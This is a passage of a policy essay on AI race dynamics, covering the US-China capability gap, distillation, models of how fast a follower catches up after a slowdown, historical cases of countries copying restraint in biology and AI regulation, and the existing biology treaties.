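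That may be why two government testers disagreed in 2026. According to The Decoder, the US government's testing centre found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and concluded that the gap was widening. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The British comparison included GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.AI (also called Zhipu) released in June, after the American test.

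The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Stanford University judged in its 2026 AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. But we can't convert a lead in points into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

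Most of these estimates rely on release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which would make it roughly nine months.

### How much of China's progress depends on American work

The best-known form of fast-following is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a finished one. American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that uses distillation can give its model many of the same skills without paying for the trials. Chinese developers can also wait a few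 months and buy training data for much less than American companies paid for it. And they can reproduce a system once they know it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little information about it was public.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated how far behind China would be without distillation. It estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. The institute observed a lead of about six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation. Distillation is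 therefore worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

There is little evidence of how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. ChinaTalk mentions DeepSeek's own experiments. In one, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test. This confirms that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but it doesn't measure distillation's share of China's progress. Better algorithms would also shrink a 13-month lead. ChinaTalk doubts that explanation, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and American companies can adopt the Chinese ones.

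Other estimates of the effect are similar. The institute's own report, which IFP published in August with older figures (ten times the computing power and a lead of about eight months), cited a US industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks stopping it could almost double a gap of three to six months. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he calls most distillation routine data processing and says the campaigns that Anthropic reported had a very mixed impact. The blog Interconnected argues that China's large technology firms have plenty of their own data and need distillation much less than the independent laboratories do.

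In late 2026 American companies made their models harder to copy through distillation, which partly tested whether Chinese developers depend on them. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of the new safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The delay fits the view that Chinese developers depend on American models, but this is one anonymous account of one company, and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, has denied that distillation explains its models' gains.

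The Institute for Progress's 13-month gap puts an upper limit on the catch-up time. If American companies stopped today, Chinese companies would need about six and a half months to draw level at their present speed. If they had never copied anything, they would be 13 months behind and would need 13 months. They have already copied a great deal and could keep learning from existing models, so their catch-up time should be between those figures. The AI Futures Project estimates a gap of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, which is near the top of that range. The project presents its catch-up estimate as a judgement, not a measurement.

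### How help from the leader fades

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains with an equation why the catch-up time is longer than the gap. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower then advances each month by

a + δG

If the leader stops, a stays the same, but δG shrinks as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. With these values held constant, the follower draws level after

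ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Suppose we measure the gap in months of normal progress, so that a follower that keeps pace moves at a speed of 1. With a gap of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the equations give an a of about 0.20 and a δ of about 0.13. After the leader halts, the follower slows down like this:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Speed from learning | Speed from own research | Total speed |
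| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and takes more than eight months to close the rest. In the full version of Gan's model, research also speeds up as computing power grows and models improve. In this version, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress.

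Gan took both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose a and δ to fit them, so the model does not confirm the project's estimate. It does imply that, if both figures are right, China currently gets about four-fifths of its progress from American work. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month gap and 58 percent for an eight-month one.

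Computing power offers a rough check on the 12-month catch-up time. Gan assumes that the follower does as much of its own research as a country with about a sixtieth (1.7 percent) of the leader's computing power. The Institute for Progress puts China's computing power at a sixteenth of America's. If China's own research is that much stronger, it depends less on American work than Gan assumes and would catch up sooner. Gan also works out a similar case, in which the follower starts six months behind and needs 9.1 months to catch up. A catch-up time of nine to 12 months therefore fits the available figures better than a firm 12.

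### A halt, a partial slowdown and a delay in releases

If the United States halted completely, China would draw level after about the catch-up time. In Gan's scenario, the leader loses its lead during a 12-month halt, which it spends on safety research. It then restarts with the computing power it has accumulated and soon pulls ahead again, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

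A partial slowdown can last much longer. In the earlier arithmetic on how much time a lead can buy, a rival that kept its full speed drew level with a half-speed leader after 12 months. In Gan's model the rival slows down too, and the gap settles where the two speeds match. The simple version above, with a leader that changes speed for good, gives these results:

| Leader's speed | Where the gap settles | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
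| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 4.1 months | 9.8 months |
| 50% | 2.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 0.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 10% | The follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

The leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but it gives up much of its lead. A government might not accept a lead of two months. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to slow down comfortably. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

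In practice, a slowdown means using a smaller share of computing power to make models more capable. Gan calculates that the leader could cut that share from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent without ever losing its lead, but the figure is that low because Gan assumes a very weak follower. Once the two countries are level, the one with more computing power in research moves faster. If China also puts half of its computing power into research, the share the United States needs to keep its lead is 50 percent divided by its advantage in computing power. That is about 3 percent with a sixteenfold advantage, about 6 percent with a ninefold advantage (Parrack's figure for the two countries), and about 14 percent with a 3.5-fold advantage (Parrack's ratio between single laboratories). The AI Futures Project's proposal to leave 5 percent for capability research would keep the lead indefinitely only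 if the advantage were more than tenfold.

Companies could also keep building at full speed but delay the release of each model, for example to test it longer. ChinaTalk argues that this would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. If they could learn only from released models, Gan's equation implies that they would stay six months behind the latest release. An extra six-month delay would then put them 12 months behind the best unreleased model. The real effect would be smaller, since ideas also spread in other ways.

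A release delay protects the American lead partly because it doesn't slow the development of the most advanced models. It would give defenders time to prepare for a new model's abilities, but it would do little about dangers inside the laboratory. IFP also warns that a widening gap between a company's internal and public models could give that company too much power.

### Domestic rules that raise global risk

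Slowing down safely also depends on when the slowdown happens. Gan's simulation borrows the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month transition to AI that beats top experts, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table compares several American rules:

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries run to the end |
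| --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps its own risk in each month | 97% | 99% |

The limit on research models lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 68 percent, and the monthly cap lowers it to 65 percent. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous, so the follower can catch up using a very capable but less safe model. Under the monthly cap, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A fixed research share mostly avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

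Gan's result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice. The project prefers a cap on risk in principle, because the last stretch of development is the most dangerous and safety research benefits most from time with more capable AI. Gan's simulated rules leave out the project's plan to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The project's reasoning still holds if the rival is far behind or slows down too, but it can fail when the rival is close and racing.

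The middle column also assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country, for example by building defences. If the follower also finishes its own dangerous stretch, no American rule in the table brings the risk below 86 percent. How much the follower knows about safety then matters more than how long the leader waits. With a 12-month halt, the risk falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 percent if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This is another reason to publish safety research. The exact percentages mean little, because Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario.

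### What could change the estimates

American export rules reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, while better Chinese chips increase it. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips, smuggle others and rent most of the rest abroad. A source told Reuters, in a report in The Business Times, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that analysts told Voice of America that Huawei's chips may partly fill the gap by 2027. Huawei still lacks fast memory, and only about 16 percent of its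 2026 AI chips used memory made in China.

If China had more chips, it would catch up sooner even if the gap stayed at six months, because it would rely more on its own research, whose benefits don't fade. In Gan's calculations, a follower with about 18 percent of the leader's computing power needs 7.6 months to catch up, and one with equal computing power needs 4.4 months.

Theft could still erase the American lead almost immediately. But Chinese developers would then have nothing left to copy, and the United States could still move ahead of them if it had only slowed down.

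Open-weight models make falling behind less serious, but they also spread dangerous abilities. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If China overtook the United States and kept publishing its models' weights, American developers could copy Chinese models in turn, a possibility that Gan's model leaves out. But an American slowdown would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only to the extent that it also slowed Chinese developers.

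The new defences against distillation complicate the argument most. Anthropic reports that these defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI reports that testers now recover its models' hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies also can't easily hide a coding agent's work, because the customer has to see the code and the steps the agent took. A Chinese developer can train on both and run tests to check which code works.

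If the defences against copying hold, they will widen the American lead. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which the follower learns would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The United States could then slow down for longer before China caught up, but Chinese developers who could no longer copy American models would not slow down with it.

Some Chinese companies may give up copying anyway. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House. Zhang also argued that copying would at best keep narrowing the gap with the Americans and would make it hard to overtake them. If other laboratories do the same and succeed, China will catch up in less than the estimated nine to 12 months, because that estimate is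 based on China losing most of its speed when the American lead disappears.

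## Whether other countries copy restraint

Chinese developers copy American models, and supporters of acting first hope that Beijing would copy American restraint too. That would make the benefit of restraint much larger. In the earlier example, a law stops 40 projects at home and causes 10 abroad that are three times as risky, for a net benefit equivalent to stopping 10 domestic projects. If the law also led another country to stop 15 of its own projects, activity abroad would fall by five projects, the displacement rate would be −5/40, or −12.5 percent, and the benefit would rise to the equivalent of stopping 55 domestic projects.

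A country has copied another's restraint only if it stops projects because of the other's example. This excludes some past cases, in which a government would have passed the same law anyway or signed a ban and secretly broke it.

### The gene-splicing moratorium

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later, new methods made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with combined, or recombinant, DNA. The committee feared, for example, that harmless bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics or start to cause cancer.

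The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that nobody reported a breach.

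The US National Institutes of Health then made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and similar bodies abroad issued their own. Companies did not have to follow the American guidelines but apparently always did, which Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, attributes to social pressure. Scientists also feared legislation if they did not regulate themselves. Britain did not simply copy the Americans, since both countries were reacting to the warning in the 1974 letter. The British government set up a working party soon after the letter, and the group reported before the Asilomar meeting began.

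Grace lists the field's small size among the factors that seemed to matter. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and leading molecular biologists had signed the letter. A scientist who ignored them would have had to face them later as colleagues and reviewers. The letter also named particular experiments, so others could tell if someone broke the moratorium. That mattered because, as Berg and others later admitted, scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. The pressure may also have discouraged dissent. Grace cites a claim, based on the accounts of two inventors of the technique, that some scientists at Asilomar were afraid to speak their minds.

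Compliance was also a light burden. It delayed the work by about seven months, and the authorities relaxed the guidelines as the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg doubts that the same approach would settle later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, because money and irreconcilable ethical views now play a larger part. The organisers left military uses off the agenda, and Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly preparing to use the new technique to make weapons.

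### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On 25 November 1969, after a six-month review had found that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet actions.

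The decision ended a real weapons programme, and between 1970 and 1972 the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions while American and foreign journalists watched. Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone, which avoided a harder negotiation over chemical weapons. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It would have been much harder to negotiate if the United States had wanted to keep its arsenal.

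The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. It had worked on natural pathogens since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) concludes that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to create a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. That programme became the largest in the world and ran for about two decades, until President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention. Iraq, which had signed the convention, and South Africa, which had ratified it, also ran secret programmes in the 1980s.

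Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's example might have strengthened the case of some officials in the Soviet defence ministry who already thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear ones. They lost to people with more to gain, such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West and saw that military projects attracted money. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

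The programme's supporters also denied that the United States had shown any restraint to copy. General Yefim Smirnov, who headed the programme, probably argued that Washington had only moved the work to companies and universities. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false, but exaggerated threats helped to secure funding.

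The Americans tried to show that they had ended their biological weapons program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through former weapons facilities that were about to become cancer laboratories, then complained that the visit was superficial. The complaint may have been an excuse, but a visit to an empty laboratory in Maryland could not rule out a secret one elsewhere.

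On this account, the Soviet Union was not taking over work that the Americans had dropped, and the displacement rate was probably near zero. The Soviet programme would have expanded anyway, to suit Soviet scientists and to match an American programme that no longer existed. However, the evidence is incomplete because the Soviet documents remain classified and the scientists whom Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to know how leaders had made the decision.

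The historian Susan Wright noted that Nixon had given up the weapons with "the least military utility" while keeping herbicides and tear gas for use in Vietnam. The United States could therefore tolerate cheating by a rival, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The renunciation made a treaty possible and eliminated a dangerous American arsenal, but it did not make the Soviet Union follow.

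### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had trained at Rice University in Texas and at Stanford. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice, told the Associated Press that he was in China when volunteers gave their consent, though his lawyers later said he had done no research on human subjects. Stanford investigated and cleared three of its scientists who had been in contact with He. Several foreign scientists knew of the plan in advance. Some advised against it, but He went ahead, unlike Berg, who had halted an experiment after one colleague objected. None of the scientists who knew made the plan public.

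In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The government had begun to tighten its rules within three months of the announcement. According to Akst's *China Proposes New Gene-Editing Regulations*, offenders could have been banned from research for life under the draft of February 2019. The criminal ban on implanting edited embryos followed in 2021. In 2023 China extended ethics reviews to research on embryos, fetuses, tissues and health records, and set penalties for scientists who fail to report their progress to the ethics committee.

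China was mostly responding to its own scandal, not copying another country. Foreign condemnation made it harder for the government to do nothing, but the case had also shown that China's existing ban had almost no force. It is less certain that the new rules reach everyone. They left a gap for privately funded work, which the 2026 hospital regulation has probably narrowed. BioEdge's *China's revised regulation on human genome editing* points out that the exemptions from ethics review are broad, that scientists need only record their research in a national database, and that enforcement varies between regions and institutions.

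The sociologist Joy Zhang, who had warned of the funding gap, also told Times Higher Education that censorship had made it hard even for Chinese researchers to learn what He had done wrong. After leaving prison, He began promoting plans for privately funded trials of a treatment for a muscle disease. The trials would not alter embryos, but Zhang thought his quick return suggested that he faced no lasting consequences.

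Governments never agreed to the global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing proposed in 2019. A World Health Organization committee preferred a registry of experiments and better national oversight, and in 2020 a commission convened by American and British academies described how a first clinical use might proceed. Yet no government is known to have approved such a use. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans in 2019 to edit embryos for pregnancies, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. The national bans achieve much of what the moratorium would have done. Many of them are older than the scandal, so they reflect a shared aversion more than China's example.

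Governments also have a selfish reason to want other countries to be strict, since Americans surveyed by O'Brien-Udry and Pratt became less willing to fund gene editing after reading about a scandal abroad. But a government can react only to violations it knows about. He Jiankui announced the births of the gene-edited babies himself, whereas a fertility clinic that kept quiet might have escaped notice for years.

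### European rules on AI

The EU has often influenced rules elsewhere without asking anyone to agree. After it tightened its data protection law in 2016, companies around the world changed their privacy policies and many governments passed similar laws. The law professor Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. Companies may follow European rules in every market because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and governments may copy the rules themselves.

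In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that parts of the planned AI Act would spread in both ways. They thought this especially likely among large American technology companies with systems the Act would classify as high-risk. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited effect and noted that some European policymakers saw setting a worldwide standard as a critical goal.

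Some companies outside the EU cite the Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, 13 percent of which had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent cited the Act, and 47 percent of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 100 companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Many of them sell in Europe and have to obey the Act there. Citing it shows that they know the rules, but we can't tell whether they apply them to customers in other countries.

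Companies may be able to obey the Act in Europe without changing much elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives both sides of this argument. To comply with the data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and it made no sense to keep a second, weaker set. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra documents. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs the code would find it expensive to make a less safe version for other markets. If so, the Brussels effect should be strongest for frontier AI. According to Hajdari, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted at least parts of the code to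 keep their access to the European market.

Governments have copied less. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and responding to serious incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. These countries may have taken the topics from the EU or from other international talks, but most left out the legal obligations.

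South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, uses European ideas such as risk categories and transparency. It omits the EU's outright bans and heavy checks before launch, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is voluntary. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about 21,000 euros. In the EU, a company with a turnover of 1 billion euros could be fined 70 million euros for a banned practice. The Korean law also comes with tax breaks and research funds to help domestic companies grow.

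Other countries copied less of the Act, or had little choice about adopting it. Norway is incorporating the Act because it belongs to the EU's single market, while Switzerland decided against a similar law and chose smaller changes to existing ones. Canada's bill, which resembled the Act, died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in late 2024, after lawmakers weakened some provisions under pressure from industry. CEPA reports two explanations for the lack of imitators. The Act is so complicated that even European lawyers struggle with it, and many governments expect more benefits than risks from AI.

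Europe then postponed the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung had thought most likely to influence American companies. According to White & Case, lawmakers separated the AI changes from a larger package and hurried them through so that the duties on high-risk systems would not start in August 2026. Gómez-Hernández and García García, in *Anti-scale regulations*, warn that Europe may weaken its influence if it delays or dilutes its rules to catch up with the United States and China. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asks whether the United States now influences Europe instead, since European leaders called for a pause partly because they feared falling behind. The lawmakers' official reason was that technical standards were late. Both the late standards and the fear of falling behind probably played a part, and a foreign government considering a similar law had little reason to hurry.

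### California, New York and Illinois

American states have copied one another more closely. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, so the idea of regulating frontier developers did not come from California alone. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers bring it close to California's text. They dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law was still stricter than California's, with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

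Illinois went further in 2026 by adding yearly independent audits. Each state had its own concerns, but the existing laws made the next one easier to pass, because companies that already published a safety framework for California could not easily argue that publishing it for Illinois would seriously harm them. However, none of these laws slows training, so they provide little evidence about whether a rival would copy a slowdown.

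California did not copy its law from the EU. The law's duties depend on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms that have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. California's threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in China's draft export rules and in the rescinded American controls on model weights. China may have copied the number, but it would use it to decide which technology to keep in the country.

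### What copying seems to need

The cases differ in whether other governments shared the fear behind the rule, whether the technology had military value to them, and whether outsiders could detect violations.

| Restraint | Shared fear | Military value to others | Visible violations | What others did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene-splicing moratorium | Yes, among biologists | Little known at the time | Fairly, in a small field | Complied, then wrote their own guidelines |
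| US renunciation of biological weapons | Partly | High, in Moscow's view | No | Signed a treaty; some cheated |
| Bans on gene-edited babies | Yes | None | Only if somebody talks | Kept or tightened their own bans |
| EU AI Act | Weaker elsewhere | Little, since it exempts military uses | Mostly, for products | Borrowed ideas but few duties |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, in some states | None between states | Partly | Passed similar laws |

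Five cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that whether a rival copies restraint depends partly on its own estimate of military value. The American review found little military value in biological weapons, which made it easy for Nixon to give them up, but Smirnov and Ovchinnikov still found them attractive. The AI Act shows that other countries may not copy a rule even when military value is low and violations are visible, because governments that worry more about falling behind than about harm have little reason to adopt costly rules.

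By these standards, other countries look unlikely to copy restraint on frontier AI. American and Chinese officials both expect it to have great military value, and outsiders would struggle to detect a training run that a laboratory wanted to hide. Fear is more evenly shared, since China's official safety framework and American developers both warn of losing control of AI, though Trump does not. China is therefore more likely to copy a rule about released products, such as a test for dangerous abilities, than a limit on training. It already checks chatbots before release, so it would mainly have to change what it tests for.

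Gain-of-function research is a mixed case. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments have feared a laboratory leak, and openly published experiments on transmissible viruses offer little obvious military advantage. But a laboratory could do the same work without publishing it, and a government that distrusted its rival might suspect a weapons programme, as Soviet officials claimed they did after 1969.

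Fear can also grow quickly. China drafted new rules three months after He Jiankui's announcement, and CEPA thinks one notorious AI accident could lead governments to copy the European Act because it is already written. Other countries might then copy an early law years after it passed, if they could understand it and afford to enforce it.

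## What has been agreed on biology and AI so far

Governments that refuse to restrain themselves alone can build on some existing agreements. Two of these, both in biology, ban a whole activity. One bans making biological weapons, and the other bans editing genes in ways that descendants inherit. Neither provides for inspectors. On AI, governments have mostly promised to respect rights, share information and keep talking.

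### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly 190 members, but Israel has never signed it. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also destroy any weapons they have, refuse to help anyone else make them, and enforce the ban at home.

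The Biological Weapons Convention bans work according to its purpose. A government may make a virus more dangerous to test a vaccine but not to build a weapon, even if the laboratory work is identical. The convention therefore leaves most gain-of-function research to national law.

Nobody routinely checks whether countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody did while the Soviet Union ran its secret weapons programme. The convention has a support office of a few people in Geneva, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and inspects factories. Members promised in 1986 to send each other yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but only a little over half send them.

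A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

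From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the draft, members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants each year. A new international body would have visited some of them at random, and a member could have demanded an investigation of a suspicious site. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. The US government argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme can be hidden in small, ordinary-looking laboratories. It also argued that the visits would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. In December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

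Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. That seems right, but the American worry about secrets was also real. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported that US agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The US government said the work was defensive, which the convention allows. An inspector who found the model could not easily have confirmed this, and a hostile government would have had strong reason to deny it.

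In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, national laws, and scientific developments. The members asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, and in any case before the tenth review conference, which must meet by 2027. In December 2024 the group tried to agree on two new bodies, one to follow scientific advances and one to organise cooperation and aid. It decides by consensus, so a few objections blocked the plan. The group had still not agreed on a package by the end of 2025.

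In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave no details, but the offer departed from the American position in 2001 that no verification system would work.

### Modified organisms and edited embryos

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, regulates trade in living modified organisms. More than 170 parties have joined, including China and the EU. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of modified crops, have not joined.

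An exporter needs the importing country's consent before first shipping a modified organism that people will release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The country has 90 days to acknowledge the request and 270 days to decide, and silence does not count as consent. The rules are lighter for modified grain that people or animals will eat. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must report the approval to an international database within 15 days, and shippers must state that a cargo may contain modified organisms. Organisms kept in a laboratory do not need this consent.

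Parties submit national reports, and a 15-member committee examines cases of non-compliance, mostly offering advice and help. The parties together can issue a caution or publicly report a country's failure to comply, but they cannot fine anyone. Importing countries do most of the enforcement, since a customs officer can stop a shipment that lacks the right papers. American exporters therefore have to meet many of the protocol's requirements even though their government never joined. A European seed company that moved its research to North Carolina would still need approval to sell the seed for planting in Europe.

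The Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, directly limits heritable genome editing. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Article 13 of the convention allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants. The convention also forbids creating human embryos for research, but laboratory work on donated embryos can continue where national law permits it.

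About 30 countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, among them France and Spain. Germany stayed out partly because critics there thought it gave too little protection to embryos and people who cannot consent. Britain stayed out partly because its own law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence. China and the United States are not parties either. All four countries prohibit heritable editing at home, but none has joined the one treaty that bans it.

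Members must write penalties into their own laws, and the Council's secretary general can ask them to explain how they apply the convention. Nobody inspects clinics under the convention, and a patient cannot sue under it at the European Court of Human Rights.

The World Health Organization (WHO) committee that preferred a registry to a moratorium published its advice in July 2021. It also recommended that countries allow genome editing in people only under proper ethical and scientific review, that governments discourage travel to poorly regulated clinics, and that the WHO set up confidential reporting of illegal or unsafe research. The advice applies to all WHO members but is not binding, and the WHO cannot punish a researcher who leaves a trial out of the registry. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

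### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium with every molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs partly by their shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not infect it either, so it could spread widely.

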